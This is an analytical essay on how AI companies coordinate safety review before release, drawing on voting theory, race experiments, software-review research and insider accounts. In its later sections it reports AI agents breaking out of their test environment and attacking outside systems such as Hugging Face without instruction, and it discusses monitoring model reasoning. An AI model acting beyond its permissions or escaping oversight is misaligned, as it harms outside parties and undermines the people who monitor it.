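In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks that existing institutions often take care of the problem. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite doubts about side effects, because years of testing will follow. He expects the curse to matter most where disasters are rare, regulation is weak and the technology is new, and he thought future AI would meet all three conditions. On this view, an optimistic judgement early in development is less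 dangerous if real checks follow it, but few checks remain at public release.

### When judges make the same mistakes

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) claims that enough fallible judges, suitably arranged, could decide perfectly if they did better than chance, and that only cost prevents this. The claim holds when the judges' errors are independent, but judges in one company often read the same test results and may all miss a problem that the tests missed.

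Suppose that in half of all cases the five judges rely on one shared report and vote alike. Each still approves 10 percent of harmful models. The chance that a harmful model gets out changes as follows:

| Approvals needed | Independent judges | Shared report half the time | Shared report always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| Majority | 0.9% | 5.4% | 10% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5.0% | 10% |

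When judges rely on the same evidence, a committee loses most of the protection it offers. The unilateralist's curse also weakens, because there are fewer separate chances for someone to be too optimistic. If the judges always vote alike, five judges reach the same decision as one would, no matter how many approvals the rule requires.

Adding more judges does not help much either when their votes are correlated. According to *Odds Law* (2026), n judges are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent judges, where γ is the correlation between their votes. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent judges, and a thousand with a correlation of 0.1 count as about ten.

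Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how strongly AI judges' errors are correlated. They had 28 language models approve or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions, and collected 174,384 votes. Open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6 in the underlying scores that produce their votes. Asking one model three times and taking the majority barely helped, because the model mostly repeated its errors. If each judge is right 90 percent of the time and the correlation is 0.6, then under Li and Hai's formula, adding judges lowers the majority's error rate from a single judge's 10 percent towards 4.9 percent, but never below it.

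The judges were AI models working on questions with known answers, so the figures don't carry over to executives deciding on a release. They are more directly relevant where developers use AI models to check other AI models. Li and Hai also found that basing the number of required approvals on the severity of each type of error reduced losses by 15.7 percent compared with a simple majority. About four-fifths of that improvement didn't require modelling the correlation.

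Unanimous approval is also less reassuring when the approvers' errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. All 14 are wrong about five times in 100 million if they err independently, but 1.5 percent of the time if their underlying scores have a correlation of 0.5.

Shared incentives can do more damage than shared evidence, because they can push every judge the same way. Suppose a launch deadline, or owning shares that would gain value with a launch, raises each judge's chance of approving a harmful model from 10 to 60 percent. A majority of five then approves it 68 percent of the time, so the committee does worse than one member would alone. Adding judges with the same incentive would make approval even more likely, so the company needs judges who do not gain from the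 launch.

### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of a decision that one actor can make for everybody, because nobody can recall the copies. Anyone who holds the weights can publish them, so sharing them with partners before a planned release increases the number of people who could release them early.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list further risks of open weights: users can remove a model's safeguards, developers cannot watch for misuse as they can on their own servers, and later improvements can make a model more capable than when the developer tested it. They accept that open weights have clear benefits, including for safety research, and want developers to weigh these against the risks case by case. But they call it irresponsible to publish the weights of a model that could create weapons of mass destruction.

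Open weights also spread access and control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that open weights give small developers technology that would be too expensive for them to build. It says competition will probably increase among companies that make applications, but that the effect on competition among companies that build the models is uncertain.

The case for withholding weights also depends on what others have already published. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, which made its release more serious than that of a weak model. But open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot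 AI performed about as well, so withholding gpt-oss-120b would have kept little from anyone who could use them.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a model on the premise that withholding delays only people who have no other route to a similar capability. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, a restriction gives attackers an advantage in access. Commey compares controlled access, early access for defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions, and finds that each is best under some conditions. Faster substitution by attackers does not by itself justify publishing, because casual misuse or an irreversible loss can outweigh the benefit to defenders.

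Giving defenders early access lets the developer change its mind before publishing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of openness that depend on how safe a developer has shown its model to be. But the curse remains if each developer decides which tier its own model belongs in.

### When one veto is enough

If any reviewer in a company can block a release, the most pessimistic reviewer decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse and mention the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In the example above, five independent reviewers with vetoes would together block 41 percent of safe models, and ten would block 65 percent.

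The formulas leave out that a company can reconsider a blocked release but cannot take back published weights. Suppose a team may submit a model five times, and five reviewers, who must all approve it, judge it afresh each time. A safe model then passes at some point with a probability of 98.8 percent, and a harmful one with a probability of only 0.005 percent. With a single reviewer, five attempts would let a harmful model through 41 percent of the time, the same as if any one of five people could approve it. Real reviewers would tend to repeat their earlier judgements, so resubmission would get fewer safe models approved than this. Still, a mistaken veto does much less damage if it holds a model until someone answers a specific objection than if it cancels the release.

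Even a temporary block has drawbacks. A model that finds security flaws may help defenders repair their systems, and they go without that help while they wait. If a company blocks a safe model, a less careful rival may also release first. Sah and Stiglitz find that looser approval performs relatively better when more projects are good, so a rule strict enough for the most dangerous models would be wasteful for routine updates.

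### What independent groups add

A single central reviewer has blind spots that affect everything it approves. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes Ladha's 1992 result that if groups tend to err in opposite directions, their combined majority can become more accurate even when some voters know little. Adding a second group of reviewers with different methods may therefore help more than adding staff to the first.

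Central control also makes a company or a country depend heavily on whoever holds it. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, find that the quality of managers varies more over time when fewer people choose them. Rendall and colleagues discuss the idea that the United States should reach superintelligence first and then set the safety rules. They warn of a more serious danger, that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home.

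These are strong arguments for having many independent people examine a model, but weaker ones for letting each of them release it. Another commenter on the forum post summarized the distinction as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." A company can follow that advice by having separate teams test a model independently and requiring a joint decision before release. If the joint decision had to be made across companies, whoever enforced it would hold some of the concentrated power that Rendall and colleagues fear.

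## Experiments and measurements on speed and review

The racing models predict that developers cut corners under pressure from rivals. Researchers have tested this on people playing a simplified race, and then on language models. Others have measured what happens in ordinary software companies when outsiders must approve changes, or when developers write more code than their colleagues can check.

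### People in a simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned Han and colleagues' model into an online game. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a site that supplies paid research participants, and analysed the choices of 338. Each person played a company racing one anonymous competitor. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round whatever the other player did. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

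Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Under the 60 percent cap, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap, and a person's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction held. They added the 10 percent cap after seeing the first results.

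| Cap on the risk | Unsafe choices from round two on | Expected points each if both always play Safe | Expected points each if both always play Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 59 | 7 |

The points follow from the game's rules for a race of nine rounds, the expected length. Under the 90 percent cap, people played Unsafe more than half the time, even though two players who always did so would expect to lose almost everything. One reason may be that playing Unsafe only occasionally carried a risk far below the cap. A single Unsafe choice in nine rounds beats someone who always plays Safe. It carries a 10 percent risk of a setback under the 90 percent cap and a 7 percent risk under the 60 percent cap, so the two conditions looked similar to anyone who wanted only a small lead.

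People did play Unsafe more often under the 10 percent cap, and the difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison. But Fernández Domingos and Han ran the three conditions on different dates, and the mix of players differed. South Africans made up 69 percent of players under the 10 percent cap and 23 percent under the 60 percent cap. The difference in Unsafe play was not significant in a regression that adjusted for nationality, sex, age and willingness to take risks.

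### What went with Unsafe choices

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Exploratory results like these need more caution, because researchers who try many comparisons will find some patterns by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to play Unsafe if their competitor had just done so. For a player who had just played Safe and whose position in the race was average, the coefficient was 0.607, which multiplies the odds of playing Unsafe by about 1.8. That would raise a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe to about 65 percent. In the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, the coefficient was only 0.282, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3, and it was just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

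The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of playing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the regression left out the player's first-round choice. After a player had played Unsafe, the estimated relationship reversed, and players further ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again.

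If people copy their rivals, restraint may spread as well as haste. Players whose competitor had played Safe were more likely to switch to Safe. This kind of response sustains a joint slowdown in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two companies. But the competitor's move may not have caused the switch, because both players were also reacting to everything that had happened earlier in the race.

The experiment cannot measure how much competition contributed, because every player had a competitor. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game leaves out the danger to others that racing companies in Gan's model undercount. The players knew the exact risk, while AI companies disagree about theirs.

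Like the formal models, the game does not cover decentralised work inside a company, because one person made all of a company's choices. That person made them in about 20 minutes, for a bonus of at most £5.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people had played Unsafe 56 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came closest, at 54 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 played it 22 and 33 percent of the time, and three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

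Each model's races resembled one another much more than people's did. A clustering program sorted the races into eleven patterns of moves, and people produced all eleven. All of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two patterns, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Part of the difference may come from sample size, since Pham and colleagues had 340 human records and only 60 for each model.

The models also differed in what best predicted their next move. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, it was the competitor's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the cap on the risk. Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe under the lowest cap and almost never under the highest, while people's choices changed far less with the cap.

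Pham and colleagues told models that they were running a company, and varied how willing to take risks they described its executive as being. Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, from the most cautious description to the boldest. People's willingness to take risks, as measured by the gambles, had almost no relation to how they played.

Adding competitors did not steadily increase Unsafe play, although most of the formal models would suggest that it should. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. This is only weak evidence against the formal models, because adding players also changed the payoffs, and each combination of language model, group size and risk level had only ten races.

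It is unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Both researchers behind the human experiment also worked on this study, so it isn't an independent check. Its results are a reason not to use language models as cheap substitutes for people in experiments on racing, and they are even weaker evidence about companies than the results of the human game.

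### Outside approval in ordinary software

Many software companies require someone outside a team to approve the team's changes before they go live. This may be a senior manager or a "change advisory board", a committee that reviews changes from across the company. Researchers have compared companies that use this form of coordinated review with companies that do not.

The best-known comparison comes from DORA, a research programme that surveys software organisations. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim analysed its data from 2014 to 2017 in their book *Accelerate* (2018). According to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, they found that companies with outside approval delivered changes more slowly and less often, and took longer to restore service after a failure. They found no correlation between outside approval and the change fail rate, the share of changes that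 go wrong once live, and concluded that outside approval was worse than no approval process.

In 2019, DORA again found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failures. DORA's *streamlining change approval* explains how such review could even cause failures. When approval is slow, teams release larger batches of changes less often, and a large batch does more damage if something in it is wrong. DORA reports that its data supported this explanation. It adds that people far removed from a change might not understand its implications.

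Some boards also rarely reject changes. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a study of financial firms whose boards approved over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed. At some firms, the board rejected no changes in 2019. A high approval rate can mean the board is a formality, but it can also mean teams fix or drop weak proposals before the board sees them.

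These surveys show a correlation, and the cause could run the other way, because companies often add approvals after a run of failures, a habit that DORA itself warns against. If companies with fragile systems are more likely to have approval boards, a board could prevent some failures and still appear to make no difference.

DORA (2019) advised organisations to replace heavyweight outside approval with review by colleagues during development, supported by automated tests and monitoring to catch what those colleagues missed. This still prevents developers from approving their own work, and it moves the check closer to people who understand the change. DORA also recommended that companies identify high-risk changes early and examine them more closely, and it left decisions between time-to-market and business risk to senior boards. Releasing a powerful new AI model is such a decision, so senior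 people would still make it under DORA's advice.

Later DORA research examined the effects of AI tools. According to the reference article *DevOps Research and Assessment*, one report linked their adoption to worse software delivery performance but also listed productivity and job satisfaction among the benefits.

### When AI writes more than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that tried to double its output with AI. The company sells customer-support software to businesses, and it gave its developers AI coding tools without spending limits. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes it part of the shared version.

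He and colleagues studied records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably accounts for only part of that increase. They compared developers with their own earlier output and with other developers at the company in the same month, and estimated that AI had raised output by 46 percent at the level of use the company had reached. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14 and 18 percent after a developer started using AI, but neither result was statistically significant at the usual level.

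The company now had about three times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only one and a half times as many people reviewing them. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the company handed much of the work to AI:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |

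Visible failures did not increase proportionally. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out a slower one. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change, so counting reverts misses hidden security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain.

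The total number of failures can also grow while their share stays stable. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer's reverts had grown to 1.4 times their earlier number and total pull requests per developer to 1.8 times. A company can accept more failures in return for more output if each one does little harm, but the total matters more than the share if a single failure could be catastrophic.

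AI reviewers may not do the job as well as the human reviewers they displaced. Li and Hai found that language models often make the same mistakes as each other, so a model reviewing code may miss faults that a similar model wrote. The company's record of reverts can't show whether that happened, because a fault that every reviewer misses may never lead to a revert.

People also seem to be reviewing code less closely at organisations that build AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. In the typical quarter, the share of changes reviewed by someone other than the author was 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it came partly from who submitted the changes. Human comments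 per thousand lines of code fell for both AI-written and other changes. Public code leaves out the private systems companies use to train and test their main models, where a missed fault could matter more.

Many open-source projects record even less review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of about 33,600 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 percent of merged pull requests by people working with AI received no outside review or comment. Maintainers may have read some of these changes without recording a review.

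Studies disagree on whether AI-written changes move through review faster. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that AI-written changes merged sooner than human ones on average, possibly because people gave the agents narrower tasks. He et al. compared changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusted for size, and found that AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to merging.

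### Why a model release is different

A software team can often undo a bad change by restoring the previous version, so DORA can recommend catching problems quickly over trying to prevent them all. The advice works if failures show up soon, do limited damage in the meantime and end once the old version is back.

Small updates to a hosted AI model may meet those conditions, because the developer can watch how people use the model and switch back if something goes wrong. A more capable model may not meet them, since an attacker could use it to break into a hospital's systems before the developer noticed, and withdrawing the model would not undo the attack. With open weights, the developer cannot switch back.

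DORA's preference for small batches is also hard to apply to new AI models. A software team can split a large change into many small ones and check each as it goes live, but a newly trained model arrives with all its new abilities at once. Staged release limits how many people can use those abilities at first, but not how much has changed since the last model. The DORA findings are therefore a good argument against sending every routine update to a central committee, and a weak one against a release gate for a major new model. The warning about distant approvers still applies, because executives who know a model only from a summary of its tests may also misjudge it.

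Software researchers can compare approval processes partly because they have a common measure of failure, the change fail rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a similar measure for AI models. The developer takes real conversations with its current model, has the new model write the next reply, and uses an automated audit to estimate how often the new model misbehaves. After release, the developer repeats the measurement on real use to check the estimate. If several developers published both figures, outsiders could compare how well their reviews predicted misbehavior. The method checks only one reply at a time, though, so it could miss failures that develop while an agent works through a long task.

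### How long developers test before release

To test directly whether faster companies review less, researchers would need to know when training ended, when safety testing began and finished, and when the model came out, for many models. No public dataset appears to record all of these dates. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examined what developers disclosed about 41 releases of open-weight and fully open models. Developers gave the length of development for only two, and even that figure would not show how much of the time went to testing.

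Some dates at the end of the process are public. Commey compared when developers announced five models with when they published the weights. The gap was eleven days for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and nearly nine months for the full GPT-2. But a developer may already have finished its tests before the announcement, and Kimi K3 was open to users on Moonshot's own servers from the day it was announced. Commey wants release records to include the dates of announcement, hosted access and publication of the weights, and the date when each type of user could actually run the model. Such records would show how quickly access spreads but would not cover testing.

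*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, would require developers to report how long their safety teams had to interpret the results before deployment. To get full credit, they would have to give at least a rough figure, such as a number of days. According to the standard, some past releases left teams only a few hours or days, which is too short for good judgement.

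Outside testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Longer access may delay the release and does not guarantee a better test. A developer may keep changing the model during a review of 20 business days, so the testers assess a different version from the one customers get.

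The number of days would be an imperfect measure even if every developer published it. One company might spend a month before launch on pricing and product design and do little testing, while another might run thousands of automated tests in a day. To compare them fairly, researchers would also need to know what each company tested, whether the results changed its plans, and what went wrong after release.

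## What people inside the companies report

AI companies publish so little about their testing that outsiders depend heavily on people who have worked there to learn how research and review fit together. Many of these people spoke after leaving, some while in a dispute with their former employer.

### How OpenAI built Codex in seven weeks

Calvin French-Owen (2025) spent about a year at OpenAI and helped launch Codex, its AI agent for writing software. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, published three weeks after he left, he describes a company where a few people could start a project without asking permission. If the project looked promising, a team formed around it. When he arrived, he asked about the plan for the next quarter and learned there was none, though OpenAI later introduced one.

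Three or four prototypes of Codex existed before the company decided to push for a launch. Whichever team planned to do the work usually made the decisions, so teams also duplicated each other's work in less useful ways. French-Owen saw about half a dozen code libraries for jobs such as managing queues.

A team of about 17 people then built Codex in seven weeks, counting from the first lines of code. When they asked the ChatGPT team for help, two more engineers joined them the next day. French-Owen worked until 11 or midnight most nights.

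The freedom to start projects explains only part of this speed. OpenAI had set a goal of launching a coding agent in 2025 and merged two teams just before the sprint, and its executives followed the company's work closely. Independent teams produced the options, but OpenAI launched quickly by concentrating people on one product.

French-Owen also thought that OpenAI did more safety work than its critics assumed. He saw many people working on practical harms, such as hate speech, self-harm, biological weapons and prompt injection (hidden text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions). Fewer worked on what he called theoretical risks, such as AI that seeks power. OpenAI didn't publish most of its safety work, which he considered a mistake.

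He describes how the team built Codex but not how anyone reviewed it for safety, so his account can't show whether seven weeks left enough time for that. His division between practical and theoretical risks also looked outdated a year later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

### Two employees who asked for more monitoring

Months before that break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, published in September 2026, reported that executives told the pair the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

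This is stronger evidence than most recollections, because the employees wrote their warnings before anyone knew what would happen and the newspaper's reporters saw messages from the exchange. It still doesn't show that the monitoring the employees wanted would have prevented the break-in. An OpenAI spokesman told the newspaper that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but acknowledged that it needed to improve its security faster.

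The employees took their concern to people who could have ordered more monitoring across the company, and those people put the schedule first. Employees also told The New York Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security. Loose organisation therefore does not explain this failure well, and central control helps only if the people in charge will accept a delay.

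Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives raised the warnings in a letter to OpenAI on 29 October. They complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its reply to an earlier letter about its security, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

### Resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic

Jan Leike, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in 2024. The American Bazaar quotes him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities for quite some time". OpenAI later dissolved the team, and Leike now leads safety research at Anthropic. His statement is evidence of a long disagreement at a senior level, but it doesn't identify any model that OpenAI released too early.

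More safety leaders had left OpenAI by August 2026. Axios listed the head of safety systems, the head of ethics, a former head of mission alignment and a former leader of safety teams. Such a departure is not necessarily a protest, and it would be a mistake to assume a motive when the person has not given one. Before these four left, French-Owen guessed that about 70 percent of departures by OpenAI's leaders were due to the company's growth, which had changed nearly every leader's job within two or three years.

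Jacob Coxon gave reasons for resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports him saying that both companies were focused on beating each other. His complaint is therefore mainly about AI development being spread across competing companies, which tighter control inside Anthropic would not resolve.

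Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. Giving up the shares makes it more likely that he was sincere, but doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, responded publicly to Coxon. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the episode, says that Anthropic's alignment lead echoed Coxon's concerns and admitted that the company had no clear solution for aligning such powerful AI. A researcher who stays may therefore be as worried as one who leaves. Someone who expects rivals to continue anyway may think they can do more good from inside, while someone else may think staying helps the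 race along, and the number of resignations doesn't show which of them is right.

Huamani (2026) reports that Anthropic says it is acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". But Mrinank Sharma, who built and led its Safeguards Research Team, wrote when he resigned that people there, himself included, "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*. His words are too general to show that Anthropic skipped any check, but they suggest that even a company with a strong reputation for safety faces this pressure.

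### Three dismissals and an open letter

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at the company.

Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI and examined the incident from outside. Balesni was also trying to get companies to agree to keep their models "monitorable". Current models write out many of their reasoning steps before they act, and staff can read these steps for signs of bad intentions, but newer designs may do more reasoning without writing it down.

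Balesni's work shows that safety projects, like products, can begin with staff rather than leaders. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes how he posted an outside researcher's proposal on monitorability to an internal channel with about two dozen staff, including OpenAI's chief scientist. By August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. But a promise between companies needs the agreement of their leaders, unlike a prototype of Codex, which a few enthusiasts can build by themselves.

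The two sides give different accounts of what happened next. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to that outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, and helped METR with its investigation. OpenAI's security staff asked to see the researchers' phones and found that some of their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, were set to disappear.

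| Point in dispute | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Why OpenAI dismissed them | They worked closely with outside safety groups and put safety before the company's short-term interest | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once |
| Confidential information | They never shared it with outsiders | They committed a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what their letter describes |
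| Signal | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
| An executive's email | Wang had asked for her access to end, opened one message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem |

In a public reply on 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders said that they have never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that they encourage critical debate (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a research leader had already told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

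The researchers wanted OpenAI to give outside auditors lasting access, as it had promised in September, and to avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor. They also wanted staff to be able to discuss safety openly with outsiders, under clear written rules.

OpenAI has not published the evidence behind the dismissals, and the researchers say they never got a written explanation, so nobody outside can tell which account is right. The researchers say OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, while OpenAI says the policies they broke were clear. OpenAI had a reason to protect its designs, which rivals could copy. But the researchers' request for clear rules does not depend on who is right, because even if the dismissals were justified, employees who can't tell what is allowed may avoid auditors altogether.

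Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a stake in the dispute, but it points to a weakness in the informal culture that French-Owen admired. People who start work without permission can move quickly, but they have little protection if their employer later decides they needed it.

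### What happened to the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. One person became responsible for biological risks, for example, and another for hacking.

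OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told Constantin, for *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), that the team still existed and that the leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

Both sides agree that OpenAI put different people in charge of different risks, so the dispute is partly about whether that still counts as a team. The assessments continued, since OpenAI warned about Astra's hacking ability in early August, after the reported change.

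Coordinated review depends more on whether somebody looks at all the risks together before a release. Constantin argued that no single team could now see all the risks. A common boss might solve this, but an organisation chart can't show whether Jain combines the findings or merely receives them. Specialists spread across research teams may understand a model better, as DORA's research would suggest for reviewers close to the work, but they may find it harder to object if their colleagues want to launch.

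### Other ways to organise a lab

Google has repeatedly centralised its AI research. In April 2023 it merged its Brain team with DeepMind, until then a separate lab, under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Fortune (2023) quotes Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, as saying that a single team would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". In its announcement, *Google DeepMind*, the company also promised to develop more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Putting both labs under one person made a common review easier to impose but did not itself create one.

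In August 2026 Google changed its AI leadership again. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would give up daily management to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai, took charge of frontier research, the Gemini app and Gemini, Google's main family of models. Neither message mentions who reviews models for safety. Because Kavukcuoglu runs both research and the main product, Google can more easily settle a conflict between a test result and a launch date, but he is also responsible for the launch.

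Centralising did not make Google reliably fast. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule. The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?* quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which blamed a bureaucratic, slow and timid culture. Training problems or indecision can delay a release, so a late model is not evidence of careful review.

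Several Google employees said they had resigned over an April agreement that lets the US military use Google's technology. They objected to who could use the models, so more testing would not have addressed their concern. One employee told The Verge that many colleagues saw the departure of Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, as a blow to morality at Google. If staff relied on Dean to resist uses they opposed, they lost that protection when he left.

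In 2025 Meta divided its AI staff into four teams. One of them, TBD Lab, reportedly had about 50 people working on the company's most advanced models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure*, reports that Zuckerberg described the lab as "a group science project" with no deadlines from above and said he was closely involved in its hiring and operations. Having no deadlines could remove one reason to rush a test. But this is a chief executive's description of a team he was recruiting for, and it doesn't cover safety review or how the product teams decide when to launch.

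Safety research and review overlapped at Anthropic, at least in Sharma's work. His team studied defences against the use of AI for bioterrorism, and he helped put those defences into products. He also wrote one of the company's first safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Researchers who do both jobs know the system well, but they may end up judging their own defences.

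These accounts don't show that centralising research also centralised review, and none of the structures prevented serious failures. According to The New York Times, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their AI attacked outside computer systems during tests, as OpenAI's did. OpenAI had the most known incidents of concerning behaviour. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and critic, blamed OpenAI's poor security and careless training but thought its rivals were not much better. The incident counts are a poor basis for ranking the structures, because OpenAI may also have found or disclosed a larger share of its incidents than the others did.

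### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The Wall Street Journal described the aim as an international effort to slow development so that safety research could keep up. Fortune reported that the signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

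Korbak and colleagues put the number of signers from OpenAI at 394, about a third of the total. That would be roughly 13 percent of the 3,000 or more people who worked there when French-Owen left, but the share in 2026 depends on how much the company had grown by then. Staff who didn't sign may have disagreed or worried about their careers.

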